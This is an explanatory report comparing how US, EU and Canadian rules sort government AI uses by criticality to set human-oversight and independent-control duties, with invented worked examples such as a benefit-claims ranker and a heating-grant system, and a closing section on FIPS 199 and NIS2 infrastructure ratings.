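# Sorting government uses of AI by criticality: where human oversight and independent control are required

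## What is being sorted, and what does a tier decide?

Public agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to draft letters, answer questions from the public, look for tax fraud, rank claims for benefits and pick military targets. An official can fix a mistake in a draft letter in a few minutes, but a mistake in a benefit decision can leave a family without income. Governments therefore sort their uses of AI into tiers, and all uses in a tier carry the same requirements. Agencies place a use in a tier according to its criticality, meaning how much harm follows if the use goes wrong, stops, or comes under someone else's control. The United States, the European Union and Canada all have rules of this kind, though they differ in which harms they count.

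A tier can set separate requirements for human oversight and independent control. Human oversight is people's ability to understand, approve, correct and stop what an AI does. Independent control is a government's ability to keep an AI running, inspect it and change it without the consent of a foreign state or an outside provider (the company that supplies the model or the cloud service it runs on). A use may need a lot of one and very little of the other.

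### Why tiers attach to uses

Suppose a social security ministry buys access to a large language model, a program trained on text that writes text in reply to instructions. The press office uses it to draft press releases, and an officer corrects each draft before publishing it. The benefits department has the same model read applicants' files and rank their disability claims by how likely they are to be valid. Caseworkers start at the top of the list, while claims near the bottom wait or go to a fraud investigator.

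The model may be equally prone to error in both offices. An invented figure in a press release embarrasses the ministry if the press officer misses it, but an invented detail in a claimant's file may leave someone without money for months, and that person may never learn why. A single tier for the model would either burden the press office with pointless paperwork or leave claimants unprotected. Agencies therefore sort uses, where a use is one AI system doing one job in one agency.

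US federal agencies work this way under *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memo from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). Its strictest category is "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety. OMB presumes that AI is high-impact when it is a principal basis for deciding benefit claims, checking continued eligibility or detecting fraud. The category first affects how agencies report their AI. Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), they certify many uses of off-the-shelf commercial AI in bulk, but they must report every high-impact use individually. The ministry would probably include its use of AI for press releases in the bulk certificate and report its ranking of claims separately.

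Some uses of AI in a benefits office are not high-impact. OMB accepts that AI can be part of a sensitive process without being a principal basis for the decision, as when it only edits the wording of a letter after a caseworker has decided. Ranking is harder to classify. An agency could argue that its model only orders the queue and that caseworkers still decide. An official who takes that view must put it in writing and notify the agency's chief AI officer, who can overrule it.

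European law reaches a similar result through a system's intended purpose. Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act (European Commission online text), an organisation that changes the purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes a "high-risk AI system" takes on the legal duties of a provider. The original supplier must then help with documentation and technical access, unless it had clearly specified that the system must not be changed into a high-risk one. A ministry that uses an ordinary text tool for a sensitive job could therefore take on a provider's duties without access to the supplier's documentation.

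Uses also change over time. A benefits department might begin by having the model summarise files, later add a score to each summary, and eventually sort the queue by score, without buying anything new. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, describes how a system can cross risk tiers this way, and notes that the intended purpose of general-purpose systems is especially hard to determine. OMB treats a significant change in context, scope or purpose as a modification of the AI itself, which is sensible because the software may not have changed.

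### Three questions behind the word "autonomy"

Discussions of government AI often use "autonomy" for quite different things. Article 14 of the EU AI Act, including in the European Commission's text, requires oversight to match a system's "level of autonomy", meaning the autonomy of the machine. The EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act uses the word for the autonomy of the state. *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (Warso and Irion, 2026) examines the part of that proposal entitled "Autonomy", which grades cloud services by how well they resist foreign control. The University of Amsterdam's *EU plan for cloud and AI falls short on digital autonomy* (2026) uses the word in the same sense, and Hogan Lovells' *The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* uses the phrase "operational autonomy". An official who asks for "more autonomy" could therefore want less supervision of a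 machine or less dependence on an American company.

Machine autonomy is how much an AI does without a person approving each step. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, treat it as a design decision, separate from how capable the AI is. They define five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator directs all the work and the AI helps on request, while an observer mostly watches. A very capable AI has little machine autonomy if it must consult someone before every action. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) applies the same reasoning to organisations, arguing that an assessment of capability should inform the level of autonomy they allow but not determine it.

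Machine autonomy also differs from permissions, which are the data, tools and systems that an AI can read, change or set in motion. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs all day unsupervised but has access only to a calculator, so it has high machine autonomy and can do very little. Another agent might have many powerful tools but stop to ask before using them. Permissions matter to criticality because some actions are difficult to reverse. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) notes that a system's design determines whether a person must approve an action, but not whether the action can be undone. For example, a ministry can require a caseworker to approve every stopped payment, but that approval will not restore a tenancy that a claimant loses when the payment stops.

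*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), defines human oversight as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. A system with little autonomy can still be poorly overseen, for example when a model only makes recommendations but people accept whatever it recommends.

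Independent control concerns whether the government could carry on if the provider or a foreign state objected. That depends largely on where the model runs, who may change it, and whose laws bind the people operating it. The European Parliament's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) explains that an organisation can run even a large language model on its own powerful servers, although renting cloud capacity is more flexible and avoids the cost of building infrastructure. Renting also exposes the government to a sudden loss of access, which attentive caseworkers cannot prevent. Mondaq's *EU's data sovereignty response to US AI bans* reports that a leading US model was abruptly suspended nine days after the European Commission unveiled its proposal.

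Two hypothetical cases show how the answers can differ. In the first, an agency uses AI to screen applicants for clerical jobs. A wrong or discriminatory score can keep someone from getting a job, so the use needs close human oversight, and OMB presumes that pre-employment screening is high-impact. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, from OPM, the US government's personnel office, adds that not every use of AI in hiring falls under the presumption. The agency needs little independent control, however, because if the provider withdrew the service, staff could read the applications themselves, although hiring would slow down.

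A foreign ministry might use AI to index its confidential cables so that diplomats can search them. Nobody needs to approve each index entry, since a misfiled cable usually delays a search by a few minutes. But the company running the model may be able to read the cables, and so may any state that can compel that company to hand them over. Light human oversight is enough for this use, but the ministry has a strong need for independent control.

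### The three usual oversight arrangements

Most writing on oversight uses three labels, which In Principle's *Human oversight of AI systems* traces to the EU's Ethics Guidelines. A "human in the loop" usually means a person who approves each decision. A "human on the loop" watches the system and can intervene. A "human in command" sets limits on the system and can withdraw it. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, says this last role includes deciding not to use an AI system in a particular situation.

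In the benefits office, approval would mean that no refusal takes effect until a caseworker signs it. Under the watching arrangement, the system would issue refusals by default, but a supervisor could stop one before the letter went out. Under the command arrangement, officials might let the system grant small claims but never refuse any. They might then review the totals each month and switch the system off if the totals looked wrong.

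Baum and Laux (2026) argue in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that approving and watching differ in kind rather than in degree. They compare an approver to a gate, without whom the process produces no decision, and a watcher to a switch, who can redirect a process that otherwise runs by itself. The difference is clearest when the person does nothing. Claims pile up if the approving caseworker is off sick, but refusals still go out, unseen, if the supervisor with a veto is away.

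Each arrangement also has a typical weakness. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes approval as the strongest arrangement but also the slowest, and liable to become rubber-stamping when there are many cases. Watching depends on vigilance, which fades, and people who review only overall results notice harm to individuals late. The same work recommends combining the arrangements according to the stakes, with individual approval for decisions above a certain value or for vulnerable people.

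*AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) proposes a simpler match between risk and oversight, with human approval for high- and medium-risk systems, monitoring for low-risk ones, and ultimate human authority over the system's objectives in areas such as defence. This works for benefit claims, which can wait for approval, but not for every dangerous use. OMB points out that a safety mechanism may have to act at once to prevent harm, leaving no time for approval. Baum and Laux give the example of emergency braking in a self-driving car, where a person can set the trigger distance beforehand but cannot intervene in the moment. The form of oversight therefore has to depend on how fast the system must act as well as on its risk.

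Putting a person in the right position also does not guarantee oversight. Under Article 14, the people assigned to oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be aware of their tendency to over-rely on it.

### The three kinds of harm that criticality measures

Wrong output is the most familiar harm. In 2020 the English exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, according to the EDPS. A second harm is loss of service, which can occur when the AI stops because of a fault, a dispute with the provider or a foreign government's order. How serious the loss is depends on whether the agency has a fallback, a tested way to keep the service going without the AI. The third harm is interference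 by an outsider, who may gain access to the data passing through the system or steer its output.

The table applies these harms to the four uses above.

| Use | Wrong output | Loss of service | Outside access or steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting press releases | Embarrassment, usually caught before publication | Officers write the drafts | Slight; most drafts soon become public |
| Ranking benefit claims | People lose income or face unfounded investigation | Late payments, unless caseworkers can take over | Exposure of medical and financial files; altered priorities |
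| Screening clerical applicants | Unfair rejections | Slower hiring | Exposure of personal data |
| Indexing confidential cables | Slower searches | Slower searches | Exposure of state secrets |

Adding the columns into a single score would hide which safeguards each use needs, since applicant screening and cable indexing might have about the same total but need opposite safeguards. Wrong output is mainly a reason for human oversight, and the other two harms are mainly reasons for independent control. The division is not strict, because an alert overseer may notice that someone is steering the output, and a good fallback limits the damage from losing the service.

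Existing rules tend to cover one side or the other. OMB's list of risk sources includes inaccurate, unreliable and discriminatory outputs, and manipulation of the AI by an adversary. OMB leaves the confidentiality of data fed into a model to other policies, and addresses dependence on a vendor mainly through contract terms that agencies should consider. The EU's cloud proposal has roughly the opposite emphasis. It addresses foreign access, disruption of service and dependence on vendors, as the legal scholar Andrii Paziuk notes in the abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Paziuk on Public Authority under the EU Cloud and AI Act* (2026). He objects that the proposal treats a public body mainly as a purchaser of approved services, when that body must also remain able to carry out its legal duties.

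### How a tier works as a gate

A tier sets the duties an agency must meet before it may begin or continue a use. Before a high-impact use begins in the United States, the agency must test the AI under realistic conditions and complete an impact assessment. If the provider will not share the model or its code, the agency can test by sending queries and examining the answers. A reviewer within the agency who had no part in the development must look for gaps in the assessment, and a named official must sign to accept the risk.

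While the AI is in use, OMB also requires agencies to monitor its performance, train its operators, provide suitable human oversight, and give those affected a timely human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate. If a high-impact use does not comply, the agency must safely discontinue it. OMB allows exceptions for small pilots and through waivers, which the chief AI officer must justify in writing and recertify each year.

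Under these rules a use can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees it. If a caseworker's presence were enough to move the ranking of claims into a lower tier, the agency would no longer have to train that caseworker or monitor the results, and the caseworker's oversight is effective partly because of those duties. An agency should therefore judge criticality first and choose the oversight afterwards. EDPS (2026) likewise calls for more formal and fail-safe oversight where processing is likely to put people's rights at high risk, and accepts lighter approaches elsewhere.

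Requirements for independent control apply mostly when a public body buys a service. Legal Theory Blog reports that the EU proposal would require a public body to assess the risk of a use and then buy a cloud service at the assurance level the assessment indicates. This timing makes sense because an agency can retrain its caseworkers after launch, but moving a working service away from its provider may be slow and expensive.

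## Which government uses do existing rules single out for human oversight?

US, EU and Canadian rules use different methods to pick out the government uses of AI that need close human oversight. US agencies apply a general definition and a list of uses that normally meet it. The EU relies mainly on a list, while Canadian departments answer a questionnaire that produces a score. All three would probably cover the use of AI to rank disability claims, but they treat some other uses, such as translating an asylum seeker's documents, quite differently.

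### United States: a definition backed by a list

The current US rules are in OMB's 2025 memo M-25-21. Besides the "principal basis" test, its definition of high-impact AI requires that the decision or action have a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests. These include civil rights and privacy; access to education, housing, credit, jobs and critical government services; health and safety; critical infrastructure; and strategic assets such as classified information.

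"A principal basis" is a looser test than "the principal basis" would be. A model's score can be a principal basis for refusing a claim even if the caseworker also reads the medical report. But OMB does not explain how much an output must influence a decision, so whether a use meets the test is open to dispute whenever a person makes the final decision.

OMB also lists 15 categories of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact. Several involve physical danger, such as the safety-critical functions of infrastructure, emergency services and traffic control; robots and vehicles that could seriously injure someone; the use of force; hazardous chemicals; and the design of public works that would be dangerous if they failed. Others involve the state's power over individuals, including many police uses (such as identifying suspects, forecasting crime and assessing people for bail or parole),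 risk assessments of foreign nationals, biometric identification in public places, limits on protected speech, and the enforcement of sanctions. The list also covers medical diagnosis and the allocation of care, the security of government buildings, decisions about benefits, decisions about federal employees, and language translation when the response is legally binding or the conversation directly informs an agency's decision.

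OMB lists these categories because such decisions matter, but the presumption that a use meets the definition applies only where AI is a principal basis for the decision. An agency that uses AI to rank disability claims could therefore still contest the label by arguing that the ranking is not a principal basis for its decisions.

However, a use can remain in the category even when a caseworker is involved. OMB recognises that risks can arise when AI only informs a decision, or when nobody notices that a decision took place. For example, a fraud filter that leaves an application unprocessed without alerting anyone harms the applicant, even though no official has refused the application.

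OMB requires agencies to follow seven minimum practices for high-impact uses: testing, impact assessment, monitoring, training, oversight, appeals and, where appropriate, collecting feedback from users and the public.

The impact assessment probably takes the most work. The agency must compare the expected benefit with its existing process, judge whether the data suit the purpose, describe possible effects on privacy and civil rights, estimate costs, and schedule reassessments.

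OMB says much less about oversight itself. It requires oversight, intervention and accountability "suitable for high-impact use cases" and, where practicable, a fail-safe that minimises the risk of significant harm. Someone must therefore oversee AI in the high-impact tier, but the agency largely chooses how. It could try to meet the requirement with a caseworker who signs every refusal or a supervisor who can halt the system.

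An agency's chief AI officer may waive some of these practices for a particular high-impact AI system if following them would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer cannot delegate this decision and must report it to OMB within 30 days. The agency must also publish a summary where law and policy allow.

Pilots are exempt from the minimum practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies them. The agency must still apply the practices where practicable and, where possible, let people choose whether to take part. OMB sets no maximum number of participants or months, so an agency that reads "limited" generously could expose many claimants to a system with few safeguards. Outside these exceptions, agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they followed the practices, and they must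 safely stop any high-impact use that does not comply.

M-25-21 replaced OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which had separate categories for "safety-impacting" and "rights-impacting" AI. Agencies had to follow the same core practices for both, but for rights-impacting uses they also had to check whether the AI performed significantly worse for some demographic groups, notify people when its use led to an adverse decision about them, and let people choose a human alternative where practicable.

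When OMB merged the categories, it extended appeals and public feedback to all high-impact uses but dropped the requirements to notify people and let them opt out. The loss of notice weakens appeals somewhat, because a claimant who does not know AI was involved may not know what to challenge. OMB also made it easier to remove a use from the strict category. In 2024, only the chief AI officer could decide that a presumed use did not meet the definition, and had to support the decision with a documented risk assessment. Now another official can decide and notify the chief AI officer in writing.

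M-25-21 does not cover AI in national security systems, which have their own policies, and intelligence agencies are exempt from the high-impact rules. The memo's definition of AI also excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so the memo does not apply when a badly written rule in such a program cuts off a family's benefits, even though the family suffers as much as if AI had made the mistake.

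### European Union: prohibited practices and high-risk systems

The EU AI Act, which applies to companies as well as public bodies, bans certain practices in Article 5 however closely people oversee them. For example, a public authority may not score people on their social behaviour and then treat them badly in an unrelated setting. It may not predict that someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits, or build a facial recognition database by scraping images indiscriminately from the internet. Police may use live facial recognition in public places only for narrow purposes, such as finding a missing person or preventing an imminent terrorist attack, and normally need prior authorisation from a court or an independent authority.

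In 2026 the European Union added bans on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The bans took effect on 2 December. The US memo and the Canadian directive have no comparable list of banned uses, although OMB requires agencies to stop using AI if they cannot properly mitigate its risks.

Most of the Act's oversight duties apply to high-risk AI systems. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system can fall into this category in two ways. It can be a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs a third-party safety assessment under the EU laws listed in Annex I, or it can have a use listed in Annex III. The second route is more common for administrative work.

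Annex III covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. It lists specific uses within each area, so not every AI system in a courthouse or job centre is high-risk. Under essential services, for instance, it lists systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. It also lists systems that prioritise emergency calls.

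A system with a listed use can still escape the category under Article 6(3) if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence decisions. To qualify, it must do one of the following:

- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed;
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a person's assessment unless someone properly reviews it;
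- perform a preparatory task for an assessment.

In a benefits office, sorting incoming documents by type would probably be a narrow procedural task. Polishing a refusal letter after a caseworker has decided would improve completed work. Ranking the claims would almost certainly not qualify for an exemption. The law firm Cuatrecasas reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, a system is not merely preparatory if it produces a specific recommendation or evaluation. It also notes that systems that profile people are always high-risk. Profiling is the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone's health, finances, reliability or other characteristics, and a score for how likely a person's disability claim is to be valid seems to fit. The EU rule is therefore firmer than the American one, which depends on how much the caseworker relies on the ranking.

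The ministry also might not avoid the category by buying separate tools to summarise files, score them and order the queue. Gowling WLG's *Commission publishes draft guidelines on identifying high-risk AI systems under Article 6* explains that interconnected systems may count as a single system for classification. These interpretations could change. The Commission published the drafts in May 2026 and, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026), invited comments until 23 June. The guidelines are not binding, as the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) acknowledges, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

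The exemption for preparatory tasks may be too generous in some cases. The Act's recitals, which explain its provisions, list translating initial documents as an example, so an asylum office might treat a tool that translates applicants' papers as exempt. OMB, by contrast, presumes that translation is high-impact when it supports an interaction that directly informs a decision. OMB's approach seems safer here because a mistranslated date or place name can make a truthful account look inconsistent, and an official who cannot read the original may never notice.

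A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning before it sells the system or puts it into service, and must register the system in an EU database. The EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amends the Act, simplifies registration but keeps both duties. National authorities can ask to see the provider's documentation.

For systems that remain high-risk, the Act divides oversight between the provider and the deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The provider must build some measures into the product, such as a stop button, and identify others for the deployer to carry out. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A well-trained caseworker who is not allowed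 to overturn a score would not meet this standard. The deployer must also follow the instructions for use, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend its use if the deployer has reason to believe that using it as instructed may present a risk.

These articles do not generally require a person to approve each decision. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on camera footage with a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can lift this rule for police, migration, border and asylum authorities where it would be disproportionate. The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

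### When the European duties apply

As of December 2026, the duties in Articles 14 and 26 do not yet apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in the Digital Omnibus, published on 24 July 2026 according to EUR-Lex, the EU's official law database. The main reasons were delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems with a use listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk products under Annex I.

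If a system is already on the market or in service when the duties start, they apply to it only after a significant change in its design. But providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed. A benefits agency that starts using such a system to rank claims in November 2027 could therefore continue for almost three years before Articles 14 and 26 apply to it. The grace period depends on when the provider first placed that type and model on the market or in service, so another agency could buy the same unchanged system in 2028 and have the same deadline.

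The Act's general rule on staff "AI literacy" already applies, but the Digital Omnibus weakened it. Organisations must now take measures to support the AI literacy of staff who work with AI, but they do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

Public bodies must also continue to follow the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* (2024) describes the GDPR as a foundation for human involvement in automated decisions. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects. If a caseworker genuinely assesses each claim, the decisions can fall outside Article 22, but the system would still be high-risk under the AI Act.

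### Canada: a questionnaire and a score

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers systems that make administrative decisions about clients, or related assessments. Administrative decisions are those that affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. The directive includes simple rules-based software, which OMB leaves out. It also applies when an officer makes the final decision, as the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* confirms. A Canadian department that used a system to rank benefit claims would therefore be covered even if the ranking was only one consideration among many. Drafting press releases and indexing diplomatic cables would normally be outside the directive, since neither involves a decision about a client. The directive also excludes systems in test environments.

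Once a system is in scope, the department works out its tier, or "impact level", with a questionnaire. The current version, in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. Each answer carries points. The risk answers add up to a raw score, *R*, with a maximum of 169, and the mitigation answers add up to a mitigation score, *M*, with a maximum of 77. The final score, *S*, depends on whether the department has earned at least 80% of the mitigation points:

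- if *M* is below 61.6, then *S* = *R*;
- if *M* is 61.6 or more, then *S* = 0.85 × *R*.

The department then expresses *S* as a percentage of 169. A result of up to 25% is Level I, 26% to 50% is Level II, 51% to 75% is Level III, and anything higher is Level IV.

Under the 2023 version of the directive, a system at Level I or II may issue decisions without direct human involvement. At Levels III and IV, people must intervene at specific points, and a person must make the final decision. The deputy head (the department's most senior official) must also approve a Level III system, and the Treasury Board (a committee of ministers) must approve a Level IV system. Staff training becomes more demanding at each level, from none at Level I to recurring courses at Level IV. The government proposed new wording for parts of the directive in *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*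 (2024) and has since revised the directive. According to the 2026 guidance from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, the extent of human involvement still depends on the level.

For human oversight, then, the cut-off between Levels II and III matters most.

### Scoring an invented system

Suppose a Canadian department wants AI to decide applications for emergency heating grants. The system would read each applicant's income records and medical documents, then accept or refuse the application without a caseworker. The points below are invented, but the maximums come from the current questionnaire.

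| Risk area | Maximum | Heating grants | Main reason for the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 22 | 12 | Many applicants are poor or disabled |
| System | 17 | 9 | An outside company built it |
| Algorithm | 15 | 10 | Its outputs are hard to explain |
| Decision | 8 | 6 | It grants or refuses a benefit |
| Impact | 52 | 30 | A refusal may leave a home unheated |
| Data | 55 | 29 | It uses financial and medical records |
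| **Total** | **169** | **96** | |

The raw score of 96 is 56.8% of the maximum. The department earns 60 mitigation points for measures such as audit trails, data checks and an appeals process. That is 77.9% of the mitigation maximum, just short of the 80% needed for the deduction. The system is therefore at Level III, where a person must make each final decision, so the department cannot run it as planned.

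If the department consults another group that represents applicants, it gains two more mitigation points, for a total of 62. That is 80.5% of the maximum, so the department deducts 15% from the raw score. The resulting 81.6 points, or 48.3%, put the system at Level II, where it may refuse grants with no caseworker involved, even though a refusal would still leave a home unheated. Any system with a raw score between about 87 and 99 points can drop to Level II in the same way.

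There is a reasonable argument for the deduction, because better data and a working appeals process reduce risk, and departments might put less effort into them without a reward. But the reward in this case is permission to remove the caseworker, who could have prevented errors that an appeal can only correct later, for example after an applicant has spent the winter without heat.

Missing information can also lower the level. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat instructs departments that do not know the answer to a question to select the option with the lowest score. Suppose the company behind the heating-grant system will not disclose details of its data, and the resulting unknown answers remove 12 points from the raw score. The total falls to 84, or 49.7%, and the system is again at Level II, even without the mitigation deduction. The department would have fewer duties because it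 knew less about its system. Giving unknown answers the highest risk score would encourage departments to demand this information before signing a contract.

The process includes some checks. A department completes the assessment early in the design phase and again before launch. It must publish the final results, so outsiders can question its answers, and it must update the assessment when the system's functions or scope change. The safeguards that the directive requires at each level do not themselves lower the level. Only a new assessment can change it.

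### The three schemes compared

| | United States | European Union | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unit** | A use of AI in an agency | An AI system, judged by its intended purpose | A system that makes or supports administrative decisions |
| **Test** | Output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on rights or safety | Use listed in Annex III, or a regulated product or safety component | Percentage score from a questionnaire |
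| **List** | 15 presumed categories, not exhaustive | Banned practices, and specific uses in eight areas | None; the score sets the level |
| **Ways out** | Written finding that the definition does not apply; waiver; pilot | Article 6(3) exemption, never available for profiling | Test environments are outside; mitigation can lower the score |
| **Oversight duty** | "Suitable" oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable | Provider designs for oversight; deployer assigns competent people with authority | Levels I and II: no direct involvement needed. Levels III and IV: a person makes the final decision |
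| **Who decides** | An agency official, whom the chief AI officer can overrule | The provider at first; national authorities can check | The department, with approval from the deputy head at Level III or the Treasury Board at Level IV |

Of the three rules on oversight, Canada's is the strictest in its upper tiers, where it alone generally requires a person to make the final decision, and the most permissive in its lower tiers, where it expressly allows fully automated decisions. Assigning the right level is therefore especially important for Canadian departments. A US agency that correctly identifies a high-impact use still has to decide what kind of oversight would be suitable, and a European deployer has to work out what its overseers will do.

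### What a list catches and what a score catches

The heating-grant system shows the main advantage of a list, which is that two extra points for consultation would not change how the system is classified. In the United States it would be high-impact, because AI would be the principal basis for deciding who receives a benefit. In the EU it would very likely be high-risk, because it would evaluate people's eligibility for public assistance.

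A score can also hide one very serious harm among many minor factors. The Canadian questionnaire allots 52 points to impact and 8 to the type of decision, but 55 to data. A system with the maximum score for both impact and decision type, and no points for anything else, would total 60 out of 169, or 35.5%, which is Level II. A real system would almost certainly pick up points elsewhere, but it would need about 26 more to reach Level III. The directive describes Level IV decisions as often having irreversible and perpetual effects, but a system with such effects could still score below Level IV, or even below Level III.

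Lists are also better than questionnaires at identifying uses that seem harmless to the people who introduce them. An official may not think of a translation tool as helping to make decisions, and so may never open a questionnaire about automated decisions. OMB's list names translation, so an official who checks it has a reason to reconsider.

The main weakness of a list is that it can omit harmful uses. The European Union's high-risk rules do not cover tools that score applications for public permits or licences, but lawmakers warn in the Digital Omnibus that biased tools of this kind can restrict people's rights or shut some groups out of public services. Someone who cannot get a trading licence may lose their livelihood, yet Annex III does not mention these licences. The Commission can propose additions to the annex, though this takes time. A Canadian department would have to assess the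 same tool before launch, because a licence affects a person's legal rights or privileges. OMB's general definition could also cover the tool, but someone in the agency would have to recognise the effect without a list entry to prompt them.

A list also does little to distinguish serious uses from minor ones in the same category. Cancelling a small travel grant and cutting off someone's only income are both benefit decisions, so US agencies must follow the same seven practices for each. OMB tells agencies to keep their risk management proportionate to the risk, but lets them judge what is proportionate. The Canadian questionnaire asks how long the effects will last and whether they can be reversed, which should produce a higher score for the loss of income.

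Agencies can try to avoid the stricter tier under either approach. With a list, they are likely to argue about how to describe the AI's role, for example whether a ranking is a "principal basis" for a decision or only "preparatory". An outsider can understand and challenge that kind of argument. With a score, a department can reach a lower level by giving several slightly optimistic answers, each of which looks reasonable by itself. Publishing the answers helps, but a critic may have to dispute half a dozen of them to change the result.

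A government could use a list to set the minimum tier and a score to decide whether a use belongs in a higher one. Decisions on essential benefits would start at Canada's Level III, and mitigation points could not take them below it. The heating-grant system would therefore keep its caseworker. A tool for scoring trading licences could still reach a high tier through its score, even if it wasn't on the list.

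## What does the classification of critical infrastructure add?

An AI system that decides applications for emergency heating grants could judge every one correctly and still leave homes cold if it broke down in January. The US, EU and Canadian rules on AI deal mostly with wrong decisions and much less with breakdowns. Rules on critical infrastructure deal mostly with disruptions. Governments use them to sort power companies, hospitals, banks and their own computer systems largely by the harm a disruption would cause, and some of the methods would also work for AI.

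### FIPS 199: three ratings and the highest-level rule

US federal agencies rate their computer systems under FIPS 199, *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), from NIST, the US government's standards institute. The standard applies to nearly all federal systems except national security systems. It is one of a set of standards for protecting federal systems, including those that are part of critical infrastructure (Radack, *Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 199*, 2004). The Department of Labor's *UIPL 4-21* also recommends that states use it to assess their unemployment insurance systems.

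An agency considers three kinds of loss:

- confidentiality, when someone sees information without authorisation;
- integrity, when someone changes or destroys information without authorisation;
- availability, when people cannot get at the information or use the system.

The agency rates the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability for each type of information in the system. The rating is low, moderate or high, depending on whether the effect would be limited, serious, or severe to catastrophic. NIST publishes a catalogue of recommended ratings as a starting point. For information about access to health care, including decisions about who is eligible, NIST recommends low for confidentiality, moderate for integrity and low for availability.

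Suppose a US agency uses AI to rank disability claims, and gives the system these invented ratings:

| Information | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical and financial files | Moderate | Moderate | Low |
| Ranking of claims | Low | Moderate | Moderate |
| Published eligibility rules | Not applicable | Low | Low |
| **Whole system** | **Moderate** | **Moderate** | **Moderate** |

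The bottom row takes the highest rating in each column, a rule that *Selecting security control baselines*, part of NIST's guidance on security controls, calls the "high water mark". The system's overall level is then the highest of those three ratings:

level = max(confidentiality, integrity, availability)

The claims system is therefore at the moderate level. If the agency adds the home addresses of claimants who are hiding from violent partners, disclosure could get someone killed, so the system's confidentiality rating rises to high. The whole system then moves to the high level, although its other ratings have not changed.

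This rule avoids a weakness of the Canadian questionnaire, in which low scores elsewhere can offset one very serious harm. But like any single score, the overall level does not show which safeguards a system needs. All "high" systems start from the same set of security controls, so the agency might pay for backup equipment that the claims system does not need. Agencies can adjust the controls, and *RA-2 Security Categorization* lets them subdivide the three levels. For AI, keeping the separate ratings would be more useful, because confidentiality and availability matter mainly for independent control. The availability rating for the claims system could drop to low if caseworkers can sort the queue themselves within a day or two.

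FIPS 199 has a significant gap for AI because it defines a loss of integrity as unauthorised change. That definition covers a hacker who reorders the queue, but not a model that puts honest claimants last because it misreads their records. Access restrictions and tamper checks would do little to prevent that error, so a FIPS 199 rating cannot replace the tests and appeals that OMB requires.

The two US schemes also use confusingly similar terms. A "high-impact" system under FIPS 199 has at least one high rating, while OMB's "high-impact AI" depends on the AI's role in a decision. OMB applies its rules to the functions that rely on AI rather than to the entire information system. The claims system could therefore be moderate under FIPS 199 even though its ranking function is high-impact AI.

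### Critical sectors and critical functions

Other infrastructure rules classify whole organisations. The EU's NIS2 Directive, a 2022 cybersecurity law, lists sectors in two annexes. Annex I covers 11 "sectors of high criticality": energy, transport, banking, financial market infrastructure, health, drinking water, waste water, digital infrastructure, business IT services, public administration and space. Annex II adds seven "other critical sectors", such as food, chemicals, postal services and waste management.

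An organisation's tier depends on its sector and size. Large organisations in Annex I sectors are normally "essential entities". Medium-sized organisations in Annex I sectors are normally "important entities", as are medium-sized and large ones in Annex II sectors. Most smaller organisations are outside the directive, but central government bodies are essential entities whatever their size.

Essential and important entities have largely the same duties. They must manage security risks (including those from suppliers), plan for backup and recovery, and send a first warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident. The main difference is in supervision. Authorities can inspect an essential entity at any time, but they normally act against an important entity only when they have evidence of a problem.

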